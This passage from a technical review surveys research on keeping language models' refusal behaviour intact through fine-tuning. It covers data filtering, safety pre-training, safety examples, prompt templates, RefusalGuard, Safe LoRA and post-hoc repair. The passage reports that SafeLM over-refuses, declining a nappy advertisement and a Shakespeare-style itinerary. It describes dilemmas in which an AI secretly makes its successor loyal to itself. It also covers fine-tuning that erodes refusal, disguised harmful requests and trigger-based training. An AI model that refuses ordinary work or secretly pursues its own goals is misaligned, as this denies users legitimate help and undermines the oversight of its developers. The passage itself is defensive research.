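The fine-tuning data consisted of harmless reverse questions, so it trained the model in the same skill that answering harmful ones requires. Ordinary fine-tuning data would probably do less damage. The last row shows that filtering can work if it also removes the facts from which a model could infer the answer, but that model's accuracy on acceptable questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

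*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, applies this more thorough approach to one narrow field, filtering hazardous biology out of the pre-training data so that the model would never learn it. Shang, Zhang and colleagues later retested such a model in *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), measuring its knowledge of the subject before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Its accuracy was 24.6% before and 25.2% after, roughly what guessing among four options would give. Zephyr 7B, a different model that had learned the material and then gone through a procedure to make it forget, rose from 28.1% to 36.3%, although the school mathematics used for fine-tuning contains no biology.

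The success of *Deep Ignorance* is compatible with the finding that filtering alone hurts, because the two projects measure different things. O'Brien and colleagues want a model that is unable to help with dangerous requests, whether or not it agrees to. Maini and colleagues want a model that declines such requests, and they count how often it complies. A filtered model could agree to a dangerous request and then write something useless, which would succeed on the first measure and quite possibly fail on the second.

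Filtering pre-training data is attractive for a few well-defined dangers, because fine-tuning on an unrelated subject such as mathematics cannot restore knowledge the model never had. It works poorly against fraud or harassment, which require only ordinary knowledge that the model also needs for legitimate work. A developer could sensibly filter out material on the first kind of danger and train the model to refuse requests involving the second.

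### Training a model to check its own text

Li and colleagues propose Safety Reflection Pretraining. Software cuts each document into segments of up to 100 words, and a small moderation model adds a label right after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category of harm. An end-of-text token follows every "Unsafe" label, so the language model learns to stop there. SafeLM instead places its tags at random positions, so they may come before the harmful words they are supposed to mark.

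Li and colleagues pre-trained a model of 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens in this form. They then used SFT on answers that contain the same kind of verdicts, starting with one on the user's request. To see which stage mattered, they added verdicts to one stage, both or neither, and supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer:

| Stages with verdicts | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
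| Neither | 64.2% |
| Pre-training only | 65.5% |
| SFT only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

Including verdicts in pre-training helped only if SFT also trained the model to give them. SFT produced most of the improvement, and pre-training with verdicts cut the remaining harmful compliance by more than half.

After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model with verdicts in both pre-training and SFT complied with almost no harmful requests. The model with verdicts only in SFT also stayed largely safe, so this test is little evidence that pre-training on verdicts protects against benign fine-tuning data. When the fine-tuning data were harmful, the model with verdicts at both stages stayed safe longer.

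Both results also depended on help from whoever runs the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of the original SFT examples into the new data and changed the chat template so that each answer had to begin with a verdict. Without these two measures, harmful compliance was 20.8% instead of 0% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, and 79.5% instead of 7.0% after harmful fine-tuning. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can require both measures, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot, and Li and colleagues say their method does not solve that case.

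### Whether SafeLM refuses too much

Maini and colleagues tested SafeLM on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects and found no increase in over-refusal, though they acknowledge a modest increase in their introduction. Li and colleagues, however, describe SafeLM's over-refusal as severe. In one of their examples, SafeLM was asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare and objected that the style was culturally inappropriate. In another, it refused to write an advertisement for nappies on the grounds that it would not promote children's products.

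The paper's figures are less dramatic than the examples. On 300 ordinary Alpaca requests, SafeLM scored 88.7% for helpful compliance, compared with 93.7% for the baseline, a difference of about 15 answers. SafeLM was also much worse at following precise instructions, scoring 13.1% against the baseline's 27.4%. However, a judge preferred SafeLM's answers to an older OpenAI model's 38% of the time, compared with 23% for the baseline's answers.

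The over-refusal is probably real, but safety pre-training may not be the cause. SafeLM and the baseline differed in instruction training as well as pre-training. Sam and colleagues kept the instruction training fixed and also tested on Alpaca requests. Models given the safety data earlier refused slightly fewer of these requests with ordinary sampling and slightly more with SafeBeam. SafeLM's odd refusals could therefore come largely from its instruction training, which trained a small model on many refusals.

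### What models read about AI

Pre-training text also contains a lot of writing about AI, including novels about rogue machines and research papers about deceptive ones. If a base model learns from this text how an AI assistant behaves, as the persona picture suggests, that writing could shape the assistant that developers later train.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with models with 6.9 billion weights. They wrote 4,174 dilemmas for an AI, each with an aligned and a misaligned choice. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. They also generated millions of documents about AIs in similar situations, some in which the AIs choose well and others in which they choose badly. They then added one kind or the other to the training text, where it made up about 1% of the total.

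The table gives the share of misaligned choices by the base models. The documents covered the situations in the first set of dilemmas but not those in the second:

| Text about AI in pre-training | Dilemmas covered by documents | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

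Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones, much as in Maini and colleagues' experiment. The effect extended to dilemmas outside the documents, which shows that the models did more than memorise answers, although both sets of dilemmas came from writing about AI safety and had the same two-choice form.

Much of the difference survived later training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models further with SFT and DPO on data from Olmo 3. When the prompt described a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on unchanged text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. They also report that the effect persisted through benign fine-tuning but did not protect against emergent misalignment.

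After SFT and DPO, however, the model first trained on text with extra stories of misaligned AI made *fewer* misaligned choices than the one trained on unchanged text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

These figures measure which option a model picks in a dilemma about its own conduct. They don't directly measure refusal, and a model could choose well in these dilemmas and still help a user commit fraud. The Olmo safety data mostly concern harmful requests from users, so SFT and DPO included little that would overwrite what the model learned from the documents. Refusal learned from documents might be less likely to survive, because task fine-tuning affects it more directly.

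Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found much less persistence. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents that associate AI with compassion for animals, and another on questions and answers with similar content. On a test of moral reasoning about animals, the model trained on documents scored 76.8% and the other scored 40.4%. After both were trained on 2,500 ordinary instruction examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they did not differ significantly.

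The two studies differ in at least two ways that could explain this. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point to the order of training, since their documents came after instruction training and the other study's came before it. They also used far less text, about 5 million tokens of documents compared with more than 5 billion. Their result is a reason not to assume that anything a model learns from documents will last.

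Timing within pre-training mattered less. Tice and colleagues gave one model good examples only in a short extra stage at the end. It saw 500 million tokens of them, about a tenth as many as a model that saw them throughout. After SFT and DPO, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other model. A developer could therefore add such examples to an existing base model without retraining it from scratch.

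### Transferring the guardrail to other models

Shang and colleagues tried to pass SafeLM's resilience on to models with ordinary pre-training. Their method is on-policy distillation. The model they want to improve, called the student, writes an answer to a prompt from SafeLM's safety data. At each position, SafeLM acts as teacher and computes its own probabilities for the next token. Training then lowers

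loss = Σₜ KL(student's probabilities at t ‖ teacher's probabilities at t)

which moves the student towards the teacher's predictions at the points its own answers actually reach. The student also trains on ordinary instructions and refusals to keep its other abilities. Llama models split text into different tokens from SafeLM, so for them the software first groups tokens that cover the same stretch of text.

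The table gives average harmful compliance on four tests, before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K:

| Student | Ordinary safety training | With transfer from SafeLM |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 2.6% → 14.2% | 0.2% → 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.6% → 18.7% | 1.7% → 11.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% → 16.7% | 0.4% → 11.9% |

SafeLM's own harmful compliance rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. The students therefore gained some of its resilience, though those from another model family gained less. Two controls with SmolLM2 help show what made the difference. When the teacher had only ordinary safety training, harmful compliance after GSM8K reached 15.8%. When SafeLM was the teacher but the student learned from SafeLM's answers rather than from answers the student wrote itself, the rate reached 15.5%.

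The protection was weak against harmful data. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the GSM8K data with unsafe answers and tested the SmolLM2 students on a separate set of requests. When 10% of the data was unsafe, harmful compliance was 51.0% with transfer and 57.4% without it. At 20% and above, transfer no longer helped, though SafeLM itself remained much safer.

The experiment also bears on whether a lasting guardrail has to come from pre-training, because the students acquired their extra resilience after their own pre-training, from a teacher that had been through safety pre-training. Someone still had to train that teacher from the start, but for the students, the kind of training seems to have mattered as well as its timing.

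SafeLM averaged 27.4% on four tests of general ability, and SmolLM2 averaged 48.0%. Most of this gap must come from differences in training other than the safety data, although Shang and colleagues present low general ability as a drawback of safety pre-training. Maini and colleagues' control model, trained on raw web text without safety data, was almost as weak as SafeLM. It scored 27.4% on MMLU and 7.0% on GSM8K, compared with 26.6% and 5.3% for SafeLM and 49.6% and 31.8% for SmolLM2.

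### Cost and scale

Putting safety into pre-training takes a lot of compute to study, because each variant requires training a new model. Sam and colleagues used 32 H100 processors for six to seven days per model, or about 5,000 processor-hours. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 processor-hours for each of their larger models. The compute required is the main reason the studies train few models and rarely repeat a run.

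It also keeps the models small. The safety-pre-trained models have at most 6.9 billion weights, and those in the studies of refusal have at most 4 billion. Their training text ranges from a few billion tokens to about 600 billion, compared with the 22 trillion that *K2-Horizon* reports. Adding a verdict after every 100 words of a 22-trillion-token text would require well over 100 billion verdicts. Li and colleagues suggest adding them only to a later part of the text. Their method kept its advantage from 135 million to 4 billion weights, but models that were given verdicts only in SFT got better at recognising unsafe text as they grew, so the benefit of pre-training might shrink in much larger models.

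The choice of fine-tuning data limits the evidence at least as much. All four studies of refusal used GSM8K for benign fine-tuning of SafeLM and the other realistically designed text models, and GSM8K does far less damage to most models than general instruction data such as Alpaca. None of these studies fine-tuned a safety-pre-trained model on Alpaca and counted its refusals, though the experiment would take very few resources now that SafeLM's weights are public.

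## Keeping refusal intact during task fine-tuning

Few companies can afford to pre-train a model again, so most have to protect the guardrails of an existing one. They can add safety examples to the fine-tuning data, limit how training changes the model, use a different prompt after training, or repair the finished model. A good method preserves refusal and still lets the model learn its task. Evaluations need to measure both, because a method that barely changed the model would preserve almost every refusal without teaching it the task.

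### Mixing safety examples into the task data

The simplest protection is to add some harmful requests with safe answers to the task data, so that the loss rises if the model stops refusing. Hsiung and colleagues tried this on the Llama 2 7B model they had trained on all of their roughly 7,700 safety examples. They added safety examples amounting to 3% of each task dataset, or about 480 for SAMSum and 1,560 for Alpaca. The task score is the overlap with reference summaries for SAMSum and the MT-Bench grade out of 10 for Alpaca:

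| Task data | Harmful compliance, nothing added | Harmful compliance, 3% added | Task score, nothing added | Task score, 3% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 29.7% | 2.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca | 32.3% | 21.7% | 5.96 | 5.66 |

Before task fine-tuning, the model complied with 3.3% of the harmful requests. The added examples therefore protected it completely when it was fine-tuned on SAMSum, but removed only about a third of its harmful compliance when it was fine-tuned on Alpaca. The Alpaca model had seen three times as many safety examples, so their number can't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that Alpaca's prompts, unlike SAMSum's dialogues to summarise, are direct requests much like the harmful ones, so the model has to learn opposite responses to similar prompts.

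Mixing in safety examples can also teach refusal to a model that had no safety training. One such version of the model complied with 63.3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on SAMSum plus the safety examples, and 17.7% afterward. Some of the refusal in the table may therefore be newly learned rather than preserved, and if so, it could depend heavily on what the added examples cover.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, tested how far that coverage extends. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K, with and without 2,483 safety examples, most of them a single sentence asking directly for something harmful. On DirectHarm4, a set of 400 similarly direct requests, the safety examples cut harmful compliance from 11.0% to 0.25%. They helped much less on 100 prompts that start like a school mathematics problem and end with a harmful request. Harmful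 compliance on these was 4% before fine-tuning, 22% after training on mathematics alone and 14% with the safety examples. Safety examples in one style clearly gave weaker protection against requests in another, though the exact rates may not carry over to other subjects because all 100 prompts are variations on one request.

Hsiung and colleagues also tested a method called Backdoor Enhanced Alignment. It puts a secret prompt in front of each safety example during training, and the deployed software adds the same prompt to users' requests. When the safety examples amounted to 1% of Alpaca, harmful compliance fell to 3.7%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, to 5.26. The protection works only while the operator keeps adding the prompt. None of these scores measures whether the models refused more harmless requests, a known side effect of safety examples.

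### Using a different prompt after training

Lyu and colleagues found that using different prompt templates for fine-tuning and deployment can protect refusal. They recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model goes into use. Their main example is Meta's system prompt for Llama 2, which asks for helpful, respectful, honest and safe answers. Developers usually keep the same template for training and use, because a mismatch might hurt performance on the task.

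This table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat after six passes through GSM8K, averaged over three seeds:

| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful compliance on DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Yes | No | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| No | Yes | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Without the safety prompt, the original model solved 20.3% of the problems, so the recommended combination kept most of the gain. Using the safety prompt throughout protected less well than never using it. The model may have learned to expect a problem after this prompt, and so to answer whatever came next. Stopping training early worked less well, because models trained and used with the same template generally became more likely to comply with harmful requests as their accuracy improved.

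The method also worked with OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, although only in a single run. Harmful compliance was 36.3% without the safety prompt, 21.5% with it during both fine-tuning and use, and 2.5% with it only during use, as the method recommends. Accuracy on easy science questions was 66.0% with the recommended combination and 65.7% without any safety prompt.

However, separating the prompts leaves the weights as they are, so the same OpenOrca model complies with over a third of the requests when the safety prompt is missing. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the prompt out. The protection was also weaker against an automated jailbreak attack. With the safety prompt in use, the attack succeeded 2% of the time on the original model and 15% on the GSM8K model trained without that prompt.

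### Limiting the size and sharpness of updates

Developers can also limit how much fine-tuning changes the model by using a lower learning rate, a gradual warm-up, Qi and colleagues' constraint on the first few tokens, or LoRA. Guo and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and with adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM). At each step, ASAM moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

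They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. The original model had 6.2% harmful compliance and scored 68.6% on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam:

| Method | Harmful compliance, 100 examples | Harmful compliance, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |
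| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |

In Llama, LoRA had lost most of its protective effect by 5,000 examples, and ASAM never gave much protection. LoRA held up better in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, where harmful compliance was 4.5% after 100 examples and 9.1% after 5,000. With ASAM, Qwen's harmful compliance started lower than Llama's, at 32.7%, but rose to 60.3%.

The comparison probably makes LoRA look better than it is. With 100 examples in batches of 32, five passes amount to about 20 updates, and LoRA's correction starts at zero, so the model may hardly have changed. Guo and colleagues measured general ability, which can reveal losses but not how much a model learned from Alpaca. Their full fine-tuning was also unusually destructive. It left the model with an MMLU score of 28%, close to guessing, and most developers would reject such a model before testing its refusals. A fairer test would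 compare LoRA with full fine-tuning at settings that teach the task equally well.

### A projection in two dimensions

Engineers can limit only the part of an update that affects refusal, instead of the whole update. They do this using projection, which splits the update into a part along a chosen direction and a part at right angles to it.

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, and the refusal direction is b = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. For a harmful request the hidden state is h = (5, 5), so the strength of its refusal signal is

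b · h = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7

Task training would change this hidden state by δ = (2, −4). The amount of that change along the refusal direction is

b · δ = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−4) = −2

so the change would reduce the refusal signal from 7 to 5. The part of the change responsible for this is the projection,

Pδ = −2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, −1.6)

and subtracting it from the original change leaves

δ − Pδ = (2, −4) − (−1.2, −1.6) = (3.2, −2.4)

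With this corrected change, the new hidden state is (8.2, 2.6). Its refusal signal is 0.6 × 8.2 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 7, the same as before. The correction also keeps most of the change available for the task, since the corrected change has a squared length of 16, compared with 20 for δ.

The calculation protects refusal only if b captures everything that refusal depends on. It also reduces task performance whenever the task requires movement along b.

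### RefusalGuard

*RefusalGuard* (2026) applies this idea to several refusal directions at once. It freezes the model's weights and trains small modules that edit the hidden states at selected layers. Before training, it finds the refusal directions in the aligned model. It then minimises

loss = task loss + λ × average of ‖Pδ‖²

where δ is now the edit that a module makes and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the worked example, ‖Pδ‖² is 4, so with λ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.4. The penalty discourages edits along the refusal directions but does not forbid them.

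In its tests on benign data, RefusalGuard kept harmful compliance low at a cost of about 2 to 4 points of task accuracy. Each cell gives the result for ordinary LoRA, then for RefusalGuard:

| Model and task data | AdvBench, harmful compliance | DirectHarm4, harmful compliance | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 42% → 5% | 39% → 7% | 78.0% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 36% → 3.5% | 34% → 5% | 81.0% → 79.3% |
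| Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA | 35% → 4% | 33% → 5.2% | 79.2% → 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenOrca | 37% → 4.8% | 34.5% → 5.5% | 82.7% → 80.4% |

These improvements are measured against LoRA models that lost far more of their refusal behavior than usual. Cao and colleagues' settings left Llama 3.1 8B's refusals intact after fine-tuning on GSM8K and MedQA, so with those settings RefusalGuard would have had almost no loss to prevent.

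Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. After RefusalGuard training on GSM8K, Gemma refused 95% of AdvBench requests, yet 28% of its answers received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. The paper also describes exact match as stricter than accuracy, but reports higher exact match than accuracy for both models on GSM8K. The safety tests contain only harmful requests, so they can't show whether RefusalGuard makes a model refuse harmless ones.

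A separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B is better evidence for the penalty because it changes only λ. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 lowered harmful compliance from 41% to 12%, while the task score fell only from 0.781 to 0.772. At 0.5, harmful compliance was 7% and the task score was 0.749.

### Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA, which Chia-Yi Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2024, adjusts the weights and needs no extra data or training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues explain that the method subtracts the base model's weights from the aligned model's and uses the difference to define a safety subspace. After ordinary LoRA training, it compares each weight update with its projection onto this subspace and replaces the update with the projection if the two are too dissimilar.

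Safe LoRA therefore keeps the part of an update that lies along the safety directions, whereas RefusalGuard penalises it. If b in the example stood for a safety direction in the weights, Safe LoRA would keep (−1.2, −1.6) and discard (3.2, −2.4). The part it keeps points in the opposite direction to b, since a projection onto a line can point either way along it. Ponkshe and colleagues' results also raise doubts about keeping this part, because in their experiments the leading alignment directions preserved more of the effect of harmful training than random directions did.

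Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on four models and chose the most accurate version of each. This table gives task accuracy followed by the share of harmful answers, for GSM8K and for a set of 10,000 science questions:

| Model | GSM8K, LoRA | GSM8K, Safe LoRA | Science, LoRA | Science, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.8% / 11.2% | 32.7% / 7.2% | 55.4% / 10.8% | 47.4% / 8.3% |
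| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 75.3% / 14.2% | 76.8% / 8.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.8% / 7.0% | 81.6% / 5.9% | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% |

On GSM8K, Safe LoRA made all four models safer and both Qwen models more accurate. On the science questions, it made both 8-billion-weight models less accurate and *more* harmful. Even the safest version of Qwen3 8B gave harmful answers 6.6% of the time and solved only 67.8% of the problems. Safe LoRA takes little enough compute to be worth trying, but a developer would have to test the result for each model and task.

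### Protection as training continues

Springer and colleagues' theorem describes how training can curve towards directions that affect refusal, so a method that only removes the initial conflict between task and safety updates may fail later. RefusalGuard applies its penalty at every step, which should help, but the penalty always uses the directions found at the start. If the model begins to produce refusals in another way, the penalty could protect the wrong directions.

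In RefusalGuard's own measurements, the method slowed the erosion of refusal but didn't stop it. Over 1,000 steps of training on Llama 3.1 8B, harmful compliance rose from 7% to 12% with RefusalGuard, compared with 41% under standard fine-tuning. With RefusalGuard, it was still rising by about one percentage point every 300 steps during the last 600 steps. This continued rise and the decline in LoRA's protection between 100 and 5,000 examples are good reasons to test a method for as long as the real training will last.

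### Repairing the finished model

Repair is attractive because a developer can fine-tune normally and add safety training afterwards. Guo and colleagues needed no more than 50 safety examples to restore refusal.

The effect of repair on general ability depended on how the developer had fine-tuned the model. When Guo and colleagues repaired Llama models fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 examples, scores on three general tests stayed almost the same or rose by up to about 2 points. But one fully fine-tuned model lost 10.6 points on yes-or-no questions after repair. Repair also recovered little of the general ability lost in full fine-tuning, raising MMLU scores by at most 2 points.

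Latif and colleagues repaired VibeThinker-3B, which other developers had made from Qwen2.5-3B by training it to reason. They used evolution strategies, a method that needs no gradients. At each step, software makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to their weights, scores the copies' answers, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. An added term pulls the weights back towards their starting values:

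new weights = current weights + α × (estimated improvement) − α × λ × (current weights − starting weights)

Here α is the learning rate and λ the strength of the pull. The training prompts were 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests. The reward favoured safe reasoning and answers for the first kind and helpful answers for the second. The table compares the repaired model with one trained without the pull and with one trained by GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, on 1,000 prompts:

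| Model | Unsafe responses | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Repaired | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| Repaired without the pull | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 88.0% |

The repair brought the unsafe rate close to the original Qwen model's 10.5%, and much of the benefit came from the pull towards the starting weights. The method used only thirty prompts but still needed a lot of compute, because it generated 90,000 responses during training. The evidence is limited to one model and one training seed. Latif and colleagues used the same Claude model to judge responses in both training and the final test, and they did not measure over-refusal.

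They included a safety prompt in training and removed it for the test, the reverse of what Lyu and colleagues recommend. The advice differs because the training data differ. Task training repeatedly pairs the safety prompt with ordinary help, which may weaken the link between that prompt and refusal. In repair, the prompt makes safe answers more common, so the reward reinforces more of them.

### Fine-tuning services and tests of the original model

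Many companies fine-tune a model through its developer's online service, so the service could apply some of these protections itself. Screening customers' data for harmful examples is sensible, but it can't prevent erosion from data that contain none. The service also controls settings that customers may not be able to change. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, OpenAI's service chose the batch size and learning rate automatically. With Meta's safety prompt in both training and use, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.75% to 27.0%. Using the prompt only after training limited compliance to 4.5%, with nearly the same accuracy in mathematics. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an older model, so the result may not apply to current services.

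Hsiung and colleagues propose that fine-tuning services compare a customer's data with the safety data used to train several candidate models, then fine-tune the model whose safety data are least similar. They also advise keeping safety data private so that attackers can't imitate them. Services could make this comparison only for models whose safety data they have, and the benefit might be modest. In the Llama models they tested, harmful compliance after benign fine-tuning was 3 to 10 points lower when the safety data were dissimilar to the fine-tuning data than when they were similar, and part of that difference existed before fine-tuning.

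A safety test of the original model gives a customer very little information about how it will behave after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues' two Llama models with extra safety training had identical scores at first but were 26 points apart after the same fine-tuning. The original result is most useful as a baseline for comparison when the same test is repeated on the fine-tuned model, with the prompt template that customers will use.

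Testing a model on a single set of harmful requests can miss damage to its safety. A model that Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned on GSM8K without a safety prompt complied with 0.26% of AdvBench requests, 11% of DirectHarm4 requests and 22% of harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting harmful requests in the format of the fine-tuning task, such as multiple-choice questions for a model trained to answer them. They also recommend measuring how coherent the answers are, so that a judge's verdicts on garbled text aren't mistaken for evidence about safety.

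The test also needs repeating before anyone trusts a small improvement. Latif and colleagues tested the same saved models twice with the same settings. The GRPO model's rate of unsafe responses was 3.0 points higher than the original model's in one run and 5.5 points lower in the other. They therefore based their main results on eight responses to each request.
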